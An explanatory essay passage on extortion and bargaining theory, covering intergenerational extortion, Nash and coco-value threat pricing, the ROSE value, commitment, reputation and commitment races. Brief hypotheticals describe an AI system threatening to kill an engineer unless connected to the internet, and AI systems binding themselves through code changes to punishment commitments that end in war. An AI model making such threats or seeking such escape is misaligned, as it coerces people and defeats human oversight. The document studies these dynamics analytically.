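Concern for others can also expose people to extortion in ordinary politics. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017) that extortion is a clear threat between generations. He thinks some climate policy proposals already involve it, and that it is latent in some tendencies of mainstream moral and political philosophy. His subtitle warns of the temptation to become a "climate mafia" posing as "an intergenerational Robin Hood".

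Suppose people alive today agree to cut emissions only if later generations pay, perhaps by repaying what today's governments borrow to fund the cuts. Later generations can't negotiate, but people who care about them might accept the deal on their behalf, because paying off a debt is better than living with severe warming. If later generations are likely to be richer, the deal can also look like a fair transfer from rich to poor. Gardiner argues that we should be wary when values such as welfare and distributive justice lead us to pay extortionists or join them.

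Whether this counts as extortion again depends on the baseline. Most people burn fuel because it is useful to them, not to frighten their descendants, so on Elhauge's test they are only giving a warning. But if later generations are entitled to a stable climate, burning fuel is a threat relative to the moral baseline. Gardiner considers an approach based on entitlements but thinks it is likely to be incomplete. Extortion between generations also raises the question of how far concern for welfare and fairness should go.

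Later generations are unusually easy targets because the people who made the demand will be dead before their victims can retaliate. But this example only partly supports the idea that caring people lose out. Concern for descendants makes the extortion possible, but the descendants bear the losses, and the people who accept the deal may lose nothing themselves.

### Losing through caution

Buhler gives a different reason to expect concern for suffering to decline, which is easy to confuse with the argument from threats. He imagines two groups competing to settle space. One, which he calls the positive utilitarians, values things like pleasure and counts nothing as bad. The other, which has "humane values", wants pleasure but also wants to avoid suffering. If the humane group expanded as fast as possible, it would expect to cause some amount of suffering, *x*, for every 10 units of value.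 Buhler calls the ratio *x*/10 its disvalue penalty. The positive utilitarians have a penalty of zero.

The humane group has a reason to slow down and work out how to avoid causing suffering, or whether to settle space at all, while its rivals can start immediately. Buhler therefore expects the civilisations that claim the most territory to care relatively little about suffering, which he calls the "Upside-focused Colonist Curse". The humane group would end up with less even if nobody made a threat and the two groups never met.

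Buhler thinks the humane group couldn't expand first and leave all its work on suffering for later. He accepts that some decisions can wait, such as how to create happy minds. But the group would need to prepare for conflict with other civilisations before meeting them, and to make sure that its own expansion didn't rely on computer processes that suffer. It would also have more to fear from errors or sabotage that corrupted its values, because a system designed to create happiness might be only a small mistake away from creating misery. If humane individuals instead joined the positive utilitarians to urge caution, Buhler expects that most of them would gradually be pushed out of the project.

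The same logic seems to apply to anything that distracts an agent from grabbing as much as possible, including pleasure. Buhler grants this but thinks the effect on concern for suffering is much stronger. He cites Carl Shulman's 2012 argument that selection against values like those of positive utilitarians would be very small. Buhler is also deeply uncertain how much the curse matters compared with other forces.

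How vulnerable an agent is to threats can differ greatly from how much caution slows its expansion. Someone who cares only about one rainforest on Earth is highly vulnerable to threats against it, but could settle other star systems as quickly as anyone. Someone who refuses to cause suffering but doesn't mind if others cause it would expand slowly, but a threat to mistreat animals wouldn't pressure them. The two arguments overlap when Buhler expects the humane group to spend time preparing for conflict. Fear of extortion could slow the group down even if nobody tried to extort it.

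### How repeated payments add up

The last step in the argument from extortion is that worse bargains shrink a value's share over time. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and grow at the same rate, but one pays the other 2% of its holdings. The 2% is an arbitrary figure chosen for illustration.

If it pays once, its share falls from 50% to 49% and stays there, because both groups keep growing at the same rate. If it pays 2% of its wealth every period, the losses compound, and its share after *n* payments is 50% × 0.98ⁿ. The final column shows what happens if the other group spends each payment on something that doesn't add to its wealth.

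| Number of payments | Payer's share if the other group keeps the money | Payer's share if the money is used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 41% | 45% |
| 25 | 30% | 38% |
| 50 | 18% | 27% |
| 100 | 7% | 12% |

The result also depends on what the extorter demands. Suppose each group starts with 100 units and grows by 5% per period, and the payer hands over a fixed 2 units each time. The payment starts at 2% of the payer's holdings and becomes a smaller fraction as they grow. After 50 payments the payer has about 32% of the two groups' combined holdings, and its share never falls below 30%. Its share would shrink towards zero only if the demands grew along with its wealth.

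Demands could recur for several reasons. Paying doesn't remove the threat, because Alice's button still works after Bob sends her $1,000, and so does anyone else's. Baumann thinks the strongest signalling effect of giving in is that it encourages other extorters, so the true cost may be much higher than the sum demanded. He also warned in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) that an extorter might become more powerful with the resources it gains. It could then make larger threats, and the payments would grow beyond 2% of the target's wealth.

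Other factors would work against repeated extortion. If many extorters made demands at once, giving in would take more of the target's resources and refusing everyone would look more attractive, so Baumann doubts that competing extorters would do very well. A target that expected further demands could also hold more of its resources in forms that are useless to an extorter, such as knowledge, which is Baumann's example. And an extorter that can bind itself to carry out a threat may also be able to bind itself never to make another. Giving in once could then end its demands, though other extorters could still make their own.

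Repetition might not matter if agents divide up the future all at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine a period of bargaining before anyone has settled much of space, in which groups trade claims to resources they can't yet reach. If those agreements held, extorters would have one main opportunity. The vulnerable group would have to give away about 64% of its holdings in a single bargain to end up with the same 18% share as after fifty small concessions.

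## Bargaining theory: what a threat is worth

Whether a vulnerable group could lose 64% of its holdings in a single bargain depends on how bargainers divide what is at stake. Most economists who study this start from John Nash's work. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considered two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get.

Nash measured what people want by utility, a number for each outcome, chosen so that someone facing a gamble cares only about the average utility it offers. He then set conditions for a reasonable agreement. The two people should never settle for one agreement if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should do equally well. Changing the units of someone's utility, like switching from miles to kilometres, should make no difference, and neither should removing options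 that the two would not have chosen anyway. Only one rule meets all these conditions. It multiplies the two people's gains over the disagreement point and picks the agreement with the largest product.

In Nash's example of barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill also handed over his box, the gains would be 8 and 6, and the product 48. If Jack felt everything a hundred times as strongly, the products would be 6,000 and 4,800, and the two would make the same trade.

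Bargainers do worse when they have more to lose if talks fail, compared with what an agreement could bring, but not when they simply care more about everything. Suppose Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide 100 unclaimed planets, each planet is worth as much to them as the last, and neither gets any if they fail. They get 50 each, however strongly Bob feels about planets. Now suppose failure would also cause suffering that Bob would give up 40 planets to prevent and that Alice doesn't mind. If Bob gets *b* planets, his gain over the disagreement point is *b* + 40 and Alice's is 100 − *b*. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of these gains, which is largest when they are equal, so Bob gets 30 planets and Alice gets 70. Bob would still get 30 if he cared ten times as much about both planets and suffering, but he would get 10 if he cared twice as much about suffering alone.

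### Choosing the disagreement point

Nash's first paper excluded extortion by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to include threats. Each side first declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and these declarations fix the disagreement point. The two sides then bargain as in the 1950 model. Anticipating this bargaining, each side declares whatever will get it the best final agreement. Nash made the large assumption that a side would carry out its declaration if talks failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found the same kind of solution in a game that two players repeat indefinitely and can write contracts about, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

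The result is simplest when the two sides can pay each other and value every dollar equally. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. In each cell below, the first vendor's profit comes first.

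| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 between them. They would make $680 if the second went to the airport instead. If they can pay each other, Nash's rule splits the $280 gain equally, so each gets $140 more than at the disagreement point. The first vendor pays the second $160 to stay at the airport, which leaves the first with $440 and the second with $240.

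Suppose the disagreement point gives the players *x* and *y*, and the most they can make together is *T*. The first player gets *x* plus half of the remaining *T* − *x* − *y*, which comes to *T*/2 + (*x* − *y*)/2. Since *T* is fixed, the first player wants a disagreement point that makes *x* − *y* as large as possible, and the second wants one that makes it as small as possible. They are therefore playing a zero-sum game over *x* − *y*. The first player ends up with *T*/2 plus half the value of that game, and the second gets the rest of *T*. Kalai and Kalai called this split the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive".

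### The price of a threat

The coco value gives the worth of any simple threat. Suppose Alice can do something that lowers Bob's payoff by *h* and her own by *c*. Declaring it as her fallback raises the difference between their payoffs by *h* − *c*, so she gains (*h* − *c*)/2 and Bob loses the same amount. If *c* is larger than *h*, the threat is worth nothing because she does better without it.

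Pressing Alice's button would cost Bob $10,000 and Alice $500, so her threat to press it is worth $4,750. She ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. In the original example, she asked for only $1,000.

| Bob's situation | What the button is worth to Alice |
|---|---|
| He has no counter-button | $4,750 |
| He has a counter-button and can go into debt | $4,250 |
| He has a counter-button and can't go into debt | $3,750 |
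| He doesn't care about losing the money | $0 |

Bob's counter-button, taken from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, costs Alice $2,000 and Bob $1,000 when he presses it. By itself, it is worth $500 to Bob and reduces Alice's advantage by the same amount. It is worth more if Bob can't go into debt, because he loses nothing by pressing it once Alice has taken all his money.

Baumann's measure, the damage Alice can do per dollar she loses, falls by more than three quarters when Bob can retaliate, but the value of her threat falls by only about a tenth. The coco value depends on the difference between the two losses, so a threat that loses Alice a lot of money can still be worth a lot if it does enough damage to Bob. Retaliation may do more to discourage Alice from making the threat than to improve Bob's terms once she has made it.

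The formula also covers threats of cruelty. Suppose again that Bob controls 99 planets and Alice controls one, which she threatens to fill with suffering. If Bob would give up *w* planets to prevent that, then *h* is *w*. Alice would lose the use of her planet if she carried out the threat, so *c* is 1, and her threat is worth (*w* − 1)/2 planets. She gets nothing if *w* is 1, and 49.5 planets, or half of what Bob owns, if *w* is 100. Bob would lose 64% of his planets if *w* were about 128.

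Caring about others can also raise the cost of Bob's own threats. Suppose pressing his counter-button would harm bystanders, and he would pay $1,500 to spare them. Taking $2,000 from Alice would then cost him $2,500 in all, so his counter-button would be worthless and her advantage would return to $4,750.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends the coco value to larger groups and applies it to "spoilers", people who profit from their power to obstruct others. If many people need one regulator's approval to produce anything, the regulator's position is worth a quarter of their output. If they need approval from two regulators, the two positions together are worth 42%, and the regulators' combined share approaches 100% as the number of required approvals grows. An agent whom many others can hurt is therefore much worse off than one with a single enemy.

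But punishing spoilers works well. If a regulator that refuses for no good reason loses half as much as the economy does, its share falls from 25% to about 6%.

### Fear of failure

Disliking risk can also hurt a bargainer. A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's solution, the more risk-averse a bargainer is, the less they get against the same opponent.

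Suppose Alice and Bob must divide $100 and get nothing if they fail. Alice values every dollar equally, while Bob's utility is the square root of the money he receives, so the first few dollars matter most to him. If Bob gets *x* dollars, Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, (100 − *x*)√*x*, which gives Bob about $33. Two people like Alice would have split the money equally. Bob gets less because the risk of getting nothing weighs heavily on him compared with the extra dollars he could win by holding out. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) reaches a similar result without Nash's conditions. In its model, each player chooses how tough to be, greater toughness raises the risk that talks collapse, and the more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

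Rausser and Simon (2016) showed in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that the 1981 result depends on how bargainers feel about breakdown and other very bad outcomes. For any bargainer, they could construct another who is more averse to every other kind of risk yet does better against every opponent. In Wei Dai's button game, for example, A could be as bold as anyone about risks smaller than ruin.

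Under different rules, risk aversion can help a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave someone worse off than if talks had failed. A risk-averse person needs better terms before accepting such a gamble. Martin J. Osborne analysed bargaining as a contest in which neither side knows exactly how risk-averse the other is, and found that someone may gain by appearing more risk-averse than they are.

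Risk aversion also has little to do with kindness. A selfish person who needs only a comfortable house and a good doctor would gain little from a thousandth planet and bargain timidly for it. A utilitarian who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good could drive a hard bargain. But someone whose moral view limits how good a world can be is risk-averse about resources, and could do badly even without threats.

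### Paying people for inventing weapons

Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, objected that the coco value encourages people to invent new ways to hurt each other. If someone finds a way to do harm that costs them nothing, and the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid it, they can expect a payment of $500 without ever doing the harm. Everyone would have a reason to build an arsenal, even though the arsenals would make nobody better off on average.

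To avoid this, Diffractor gave up one of the conditions that lead to the coco value. Kalai and Kalai showed that the coco value is the only rule that meets all five of the following conditions. The players always get the largest possible joint total. If one player's payoff is higher than the other's in every case, that player's final share is higher too. If a player receives a fixed gift whatever happens, their share goes up by exactly that amount. Adding an option that only mixes existing ones changes nothing. Gaining a new option never makes a player worse off.

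Diffractor rejects the last property and uses the game of Chicken to explain why. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

The Kalais' proof relies heavily on this property. Roughly, it starts with an Alice who can only press the button, and Bob would gladly agree to the coco value to avoid that. If more options can never hurt Alice, she must get at least as much once she is also free not to press it. But Bob could reasonably treat the two cases differently. If he paid Alice to stop a faulty machine that was about to destroy his money, he would be buying a service, whereas if she is free not to press the button, he is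 paying her to refrain from something she had no reason to do. Elhauge's test for contrived threats makes much the same distinction.

### Fallbacks that are equilibria

Diffractor's first alternative requires each side's fallback to be its best response to the other's, so that neither would want to change its plan if talks failed. Game theorists call such a pair of plans an equilibrium. The two sides then split the gains equally, as before. Diffractor prefers a broader version, called a correlated equilibrium, in which the two sides can also coordinate their plans through a shared random signal such as a coin toss.

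Alice's button is now worthless, because pressing it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. The hot-dog vendors' bargain is unchanged, because each would go to the beach whatever the other did. The second vendor's presence there is therefore ordinary competition, and the first still pays $160 to avoid it.

Diffractor acknowledged two problems with the proposal. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. In Chicken, either driver could insist on the equilibrium in which the other swerves. With more than two players, it is unclear how much a group could get by itself, because that depends on whether the players outside it work together.

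A reader of Diffractor's post pointed out that agents would also have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. Alice's $600 bet with a friend would have much the same effect. Pressing the button would then gain her $100 overall, while backing down would cost her $600, so pressing becomes her best response. The fallback leaves her with $10,100 and Bob with nothing. If they agree that she won't press, they have $19,400 between them after she pays her friend, and an equal split of the gain gives her $14,750, which is again a profit of $4,750. The reader didn't consider this a very strong objection, because people may gain by misrepresenting their preferences under the coco value too.

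Another suggestion in the same discussion was to base the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks fail. This would make it harder to profit from a threat that nobody ever carries out. But bargainers who reach a deal never find out what would have happened without one, so someone would have to estimate it from cases in which others failed to agree.

### The ROSE value

Appel's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It also assumes that the players can pay each other. It is the average of the results from two cases, one with each player moving first. The first player expects the other to respond in whatever way is best for itself, and can pay the other just enough to do something more useful instead.

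The hot-dog vendors show how it works:

1. Suppose the first vendor moves first and goes to the beach. The second would follow and make $100. By going to the airport, the second would make only $80, so the first pays $20 and keeps $580.
2. Suppose instead that the second vendor moves first and goes to the beach. The first would follow and make $300. At the airport the first would make only $240, so the second pays $60 and keeps $140.
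3. This second plan wastes money, because the two vendors make only $440 in total. The first vendor therefore proposes the arrangement that makes $680, gives the second the same $140, and keeps $540.
4. Averaging the two cases gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120.

Alice gains nothing from her button under this rule. If she moves first, she keeps $10,000 by leaving it alone and $9,500 by pressing it, which would leave Bob with nothing. If Bob moves first, he expects her to do what is best for her, which is not to press. Either way, both end up with $10,000. Destroying Bob's money would reduce the amount needed to pay him off, but it would reduce what there is to gain by the same amount.

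The rule also changes how much people pay to prevent harm that isn't threatened just to extract payment. Suppose Alice owns a farm on which treating animals cruelly would save her $10, and Bob would pay up to $1,000 to prevent it. Cruelty is her best choice if she ignores Bob, so restricting fallbacks to equilibria still allows it and doesn't help him.

| Rule | What Alice gets for her button | What Bob pays for humane farming | What the second vendor makes |
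|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | $4,750 | $505 | $240 |
| Equilibrium fallback, equal split | $0 | $505 | $240 |
| ROSE value | $0 | $10 | $120 |

Under the ROSE value, Bob only has to compensate Alice for what she gives up, so the strength of his feelings no longer increases how much he must give her. This helps people with vulnerable values but hurts others. A baker who has already made a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away would get about a cent for it. The baker can avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, but the example shows that the rule shifts gains away from people who have something useful to offer.

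Appel conceded that the rule protects people only from threats that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose Bob can grow maize, which is worth $100 to him and nothing to Alice, or clover, which is worth $60 to him and $30 to Alice, who keeps bees. Without threats, he grows maize and pays her nothing. If she can destroy $100 of his income whatever he grows, at no cost to herself, that ability is worth $50 to her under the coco value and nothing under the ROSE value. But if she can release a blight that kills only maize, he would rather grow clover. She can therefore claim the $30 that clover would bring her when she moves first, but she gets nothing when he does, for an average of $15. A blight ten times as destructive would be worth no more, because her gain depends on how much the clover is worth to her.

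This is a serious weakness, because extorters usually demand something. Suppose Alice can wire her button to go off unless Bob hands over everything he owns, and the calculation includes complying among his possible actions. When she moves first, Bob ends up with nothing whether he refuses or complies, so she can claim the whole $20,000. When he moves first, she gets $10,000. The average is $15,000, so the wired button is worth $5,000 to her, slightly more than under the coco value. Bob could cancel this out if he had an equally good device. Appel expected that if both sides perfected such threats, the result would be like tossing a coin to decide who gets their way.

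The rule may also give more than one ROSE solution when the players can't pay each other, and each player will prefer a different one. Appel suggested bargaining over which to use, then bargaining again over whatever they still disagreed about, so that less would be at stake each round. But a stubborn player could threaten to ruin everything over the last small disagreement.

The rule also does not remove the incentive to change one's preferences. If Alice came to enjoy pressing the button so much that she would need $9,000 to give it up, Bob would have to pay her that much. MacAskill worried about this kind of self-modification.

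### Does rational bargaining require the penalty?

There is a good case that it does. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that when two players can pay each other, all the major solutions that allow for threats give the same answer. Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten had derived these solutions in different ways. Raiffa, for example, was looking for a fair way to arbitrate disputes.

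This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the solutions let a player choose a fallback for the harm it does to the other side, and then treat that fallback as the starting point for a settlement. Rationality doesn't require Bob to accept that starting point. Kalai and Kalai said that no single solution suits every situation, and that theirs needs binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players.

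Economists have also proposed rules that treat threats differently. In Ray and Vohra's (2024) solution, a subgroup's threat to leave only sets a minimum on what it gets. If the subgroup could get 20 by leaving, it must get at least 20, but the threat doesn't help if it would already get 30. The ROSE solutions have a similar property when the players can't pay each other. In the example of the 100 unclaimed planets, Nash's rule cuts Bob's share from 50 to 30 when failing to agree would cause suffering he cares about. Under the ROSE rule he keeps 50, because the worse disagreement point does not increase the most that Alice could have asked for.

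The price of (*h* − *c*)/2 is therefore a feature of one family of rules, not of rational bargaining in general. This undercuts the strongest version of the second step in the argument from extortion, that agents with vulnerable values must get worse bargains. But it doesn't show that they will do as well as callous agents. Under every rule considered here, Bob has to pay something to stop cruelty that Alice finds profitable, while a callous person in his place would pay nothing. Bob also remains exposed to conditional threats, even under the rule designed to resist them.

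The parties may disagree about which rule to use. Alice would prefer the coco value and Bob would prefer to ignore contrived threats, and both positions are consistent. If neither gives way, the outcome depends on whether she would really press the button and whether he would really refuse to pay.

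## Commitment: when threats are believed and when refusing works

Pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so Bob has reason to doubt she would do it. Every extorter who would rather back down than carry out the threat gives the victim the same reason for doubt.

How much Bob must doubt Alice's threat before refusing makes sense depends on the stakes. Paying costs him $1,000 and the button would cost him $10,000, so paying makes sense if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press it if he refuses. Alice gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses. If she is bound to carry out the threat, making it is profitable on average only if he gives in more than a third of the time.

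If the button cost Alice $5,000, she would need Bob to give in more than five times in six. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann gives the Cold War as a real example of threateners with too much to lose. Either superpower could have devastated the other, but neither could sensibly have threatened a nuclear strike to extort money, because retaliation would have harmed it far more than the money would have helped.

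### How threateners make themselves believed

If nothing binds Alice to her threat, she does better by backing down once Bob has refused, and he can work this out in advance. The game theorist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a standard test, which Alice's threat fails. The test rejects any prediction that relies on players doing something they would no longer want to do when the time came.

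Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. Alice could likewise bind herself to press the button by betting that she will, or by giving it to someone with strict instructions.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) used small games like this one to show that what Alice can gain depends on the kind of commitment available to her. Bob chooses the row, Alice chooses the column, and Bob's payoff is listed first.

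| | Alice plays left | Alice plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bob plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Alice does better playing left whatever Bob does. Bob expects this and plays top, so they get 2 each. Binding herself to one column doesn't help Alice, because left still gives her 2 and right gives her 1. But she can bind herself to play right if Bob plays top, and left if he plays bottom. Bob then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom and Alice gets 3.

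Harrenstein and his co-authors proved that when two players can make conditional commitments like this, committing first never hurts. That isn't true of simple commitments, since anyone who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose. With the button, whoever commits first benefits. If Alice binds herself to press unless Bob pays, his best reply is to pay, but if Bob has already bound himself never to pay, her best reply is to leave the button alone. The proof doesn't extend to three or more players, where committing early can leave someone open to pressure from the others.

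Harrenstein and colleagues assume that commitments are unbreakable and that the players make them in a fixed order. Real commitments are less reliable. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that a threatener might carry out part of a threat to prove that it is serious, but this doesn't work if the threatener can only act in the distant future. In his example, an AI system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world by some other route. Once it had taken over, it would have no reason to carry out the threat.

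Schelling also pointed out that a threat can leave something to chance. Suppose Alice connects the button to a device that will press it with 11% probability unless Bob pays. Bob expects to lose $1,100 by refusing, so he would still rather pay. A refusal now costs Alice only $55 on average, so the threat is profitable if he gives in more than about 5% of the time. The threat is also easier to believe, because she has less to lose by letting the device run.

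### Reputation

Alice may also press the button because other people are watching. In 1978 Selten examined this idea with a story about a chain store that has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts both. A few early price wars should scare off the remaining rivals. But after the twentieth town no rivals remain to scare off, so the chain will tolerate a rival there. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but thought that deterrence would work in practice.

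In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt is enough to make deterrence work. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain likes price wars, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early to keep them unsure.

The Kreps and Wilson model can be applied to Alice if she threatens a series of people in Bob's position, one after another, and they all suspect that she might be someone who always presses. The last person pays only if the chance of this is at least 10%. When two people remain, 1% is enough, because an ordinary Alice might also press to scare the last one. Each additional person divides the required chance by ten, so an extorter who is almost certainly bluffing can collect from nearly everyone in a long line.

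Reputation can also protect targets. Whether it helps the extorter or the target depends on whose choices others are watching. If Bob faces a long line of extorters who suspect that he might never give in, he has a reason to refuse the early ones even when refusing leaves him worse off in those encounters. Some governments refuse to pay ransoms for this reason.

| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
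| One extorter | Neither has an audience, and the outcome depends on the individuals | Punishing one refusal keeps the others paying |
| Many extorters | Refusing one demand discourages the others | Both have an audience, and several patterns could be stable |

Suppose an extorter collects $1,000 each from twenty shopkeepers, and burning down a shop costs the extorter $500. If one shopkeeper refuses to pay, burning that shop may secure the $19,000 due from the other nineteen. The extorter might even welcome a refusal as a chance to set an example, so a shopkeeper known for never paying is still in danger.

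Brinkmanship, or threatening to wreck a mutually beneficial deal unless the other side offers better terms, doesn't gain from an audience in this way. A builder who walks away from a profitable job because the customer won't pay extra also proves that the threat was serious. But other customers will then prefer to hire someone else, whereas the shopkeepers can't choose a different extorter. Brinkmanship is therefore easier to resist, unless the other side has no one else to deal with, like a small supplier with only one large buyer.

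A threat to mistreat animals is extortion in this sense, because people who care about animals can't avoid it by refusing to deal with Alice. If many people share that concern, she also has many potential targets, which gives her an incentive to carry out the threat as an example to others.

### The case for refusing

The main argument for refusing is that threats depend on what the threatener expects. If Alice can predict that Bob won't pay, and has no audience to impress, threatening him can only lose her money. Someone with a policy of refusing may therefore never be threatened.

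The difficulty comes if Alice threatens him anyway. Causal decision theory recommends whichever act will cause the best results from now on. Refusing can't undo a threat Alice has already made, so a causal decision theorist will give in if the threat is credible enough. Baumann notes that a threatener who follows the same theory may also be unable to carry out its threats, because pressing the button would gain it nothing once the victim has refused.

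Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent should instead follow the policy that would have looked best before any threat arrived. Functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leads to a similar conclusion by treating a choice as the output of a procedure that other people can predict. If Alice predicted Bob's choice by working through his reasoning, that reasoning also helped determine whether she threatened him. Under both theories, he should refuse if being someone who refuses makes threats sufficiently less likely.

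Across a hundred separate pairs like Alice and Bob, the Bobs lose $100,000 in total if they are known to pay and every Alice makes a threat. If they are known to refuse, they lose $10,000 for each Alice who threatens and presses anyway, so refusing is cheaper if fewer than ten Alices do so. A causal decision theorist who could make a binding promise in advance would also choose to refuse, for the same reason. The theories differ on what someone should do if they haven't made such a promise by the time the threat arrives.

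Baumann adds that updateless agents might have a reason not to make threats. Before knowing whether she would own the button or be its target, Alice might have preferred a world without extortion. If she also thinks others reason as she does, she might not use the button for extortion even when she would gain from it. This would make some callous agents less dangerous, but only if they reason this way and believe that their choices are linked.

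A refusal policy also has to distinguish threats from other dangers. A tenant who refuses to pay rent will be evicted, because the landlord wants a tenant who pays. A driver should swerve to avoid a fallen rock, because nobody put it there to make drivers swerve. Refusal makes sense only against dangers that exist because somebody hoped the target would give in, which are roughly the ones that count as contrived under Elhauge's test. But this gives extorters a reason to make their threats look like dangers that would exist anyway, for instance by sending a representative who has no power to negotiate.

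### Giving in some of the time

Always refusing does harm when it fails, and people who honestly disagree about what is fair may end up with no deal. Yudkowsky offered a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, you and another player could each get 12 points by cooperating, but the other player insists on a deal that gives you 9 and them 14. Without a deal, you both get 8. Accepting 9 and 14 would reward them for insisting. You could accept a deal that gave you 10 and them 11, because they would get less than the 12 points the fair deal would have given them.

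You can get the same result by choosing at random whether to give in. Suppose someone must offer you a share of $10, and they offer $4 when you think $5 is fair. If you reject the offer, neither of you gets anything. If you accept with a probability slightly below five in six, they get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to offer you $5. You still get $4 most of the time.

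This also works against Alice. If she is certain to press whenever Bob refuses, he can give in just under one time in three without making her threat profitable. In general, if she demands *d* and loses *c* by pressing, he can give in with any probability below *c*/(*c* + *d*).

| Alice's demand | Most often Bob can give in | Bob's average loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | $206 |
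| $100 | 83% | $1,750 |
| $500 | 50% | $5,250 |
| $1,000 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $5,000 | 9% | $9,545 |

If Bob always refused, he would lose $10,000 each time, so giving in at random saves him a lot when the demand is small and very little when it is large. His counter-button also helps, because it would make pressing cost Alice more. He could then give in to a demand for $1,000 up to 71% of the time.

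The policy is much weaker if Alice might be bluffing. If she never presses, she loses nothing by making the threat, so any chance that Bob will give in makes it worthwhile. If she presses only one time in ten, the limit falls from 33% to about 5%. Bob also needs to know how much she would lose by pressing. If she enjoys pressing the button, or has made a bet that pays her to do it, there may be no rate at which he can safely give in.

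### The race to commit first

Refusal works if Alice takes Bob's policy as fixed and responds to it. But she could also commit to threatening him whatever his policy is, and leave him to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes where this leads for agents who choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are both "bullies" and "cowards", because they make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

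Even agents who only want to defend themselves can end up in conflict this way. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

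Even a small disagreement about what is fair can leave both sides with nothing. In the earlier example of Alice and a risk-averse Bob dividing $100, Nash's solution gives Alice about $66.67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Bob about $38.20. If Alice is committed to the first and Bob to the second, their claims add up to $104.87 and neither gets anything. Giving in at random would help. Bob thinks Alice deserves $61.80, so he could accept her demand for $66.67 nearly 93% of the time and still leave her slightly worse off, on average, than if she had accepted his terms.

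Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. He considered the objection that threats and damaging fights are rare today, and replied that AI systems might be able to commit themselves more easily, by changing their own code, and might be harder to retaliate against.

Being able to read each other's code wouldn't obviously solve the problem, since Baumann found no clear solution even when both sides can predict each other perfectly. Alice might give up because she foresees that Bob will refuse, or Bob might give in because he foresees that Alice will press on. It could even help to be the worse predictor. If Alice can read Bob's mind but he can't read hers, he can make a commitment that she is sure to see, while he can't check any commitment she makes.

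DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that updatelessness doesn't remove the problem either, because agents would still have a reason to make their decisions depend less on each other's. Bob gains by ignoring Alice's threats, while Alice gains by ignoring his refusals. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but doesn't think the argument from updatelessness shows that they will. It also doesn't follow that agents who use these decision theories will end up with more resources.

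*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) goes further, arguing that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments because they would be stuck with their initial beliefs and more often fail to coordinate. A more optimistic essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), originally claimed that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by committing itself before modelling the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the claim that a small overlap between two commitments need not lead to disaster.

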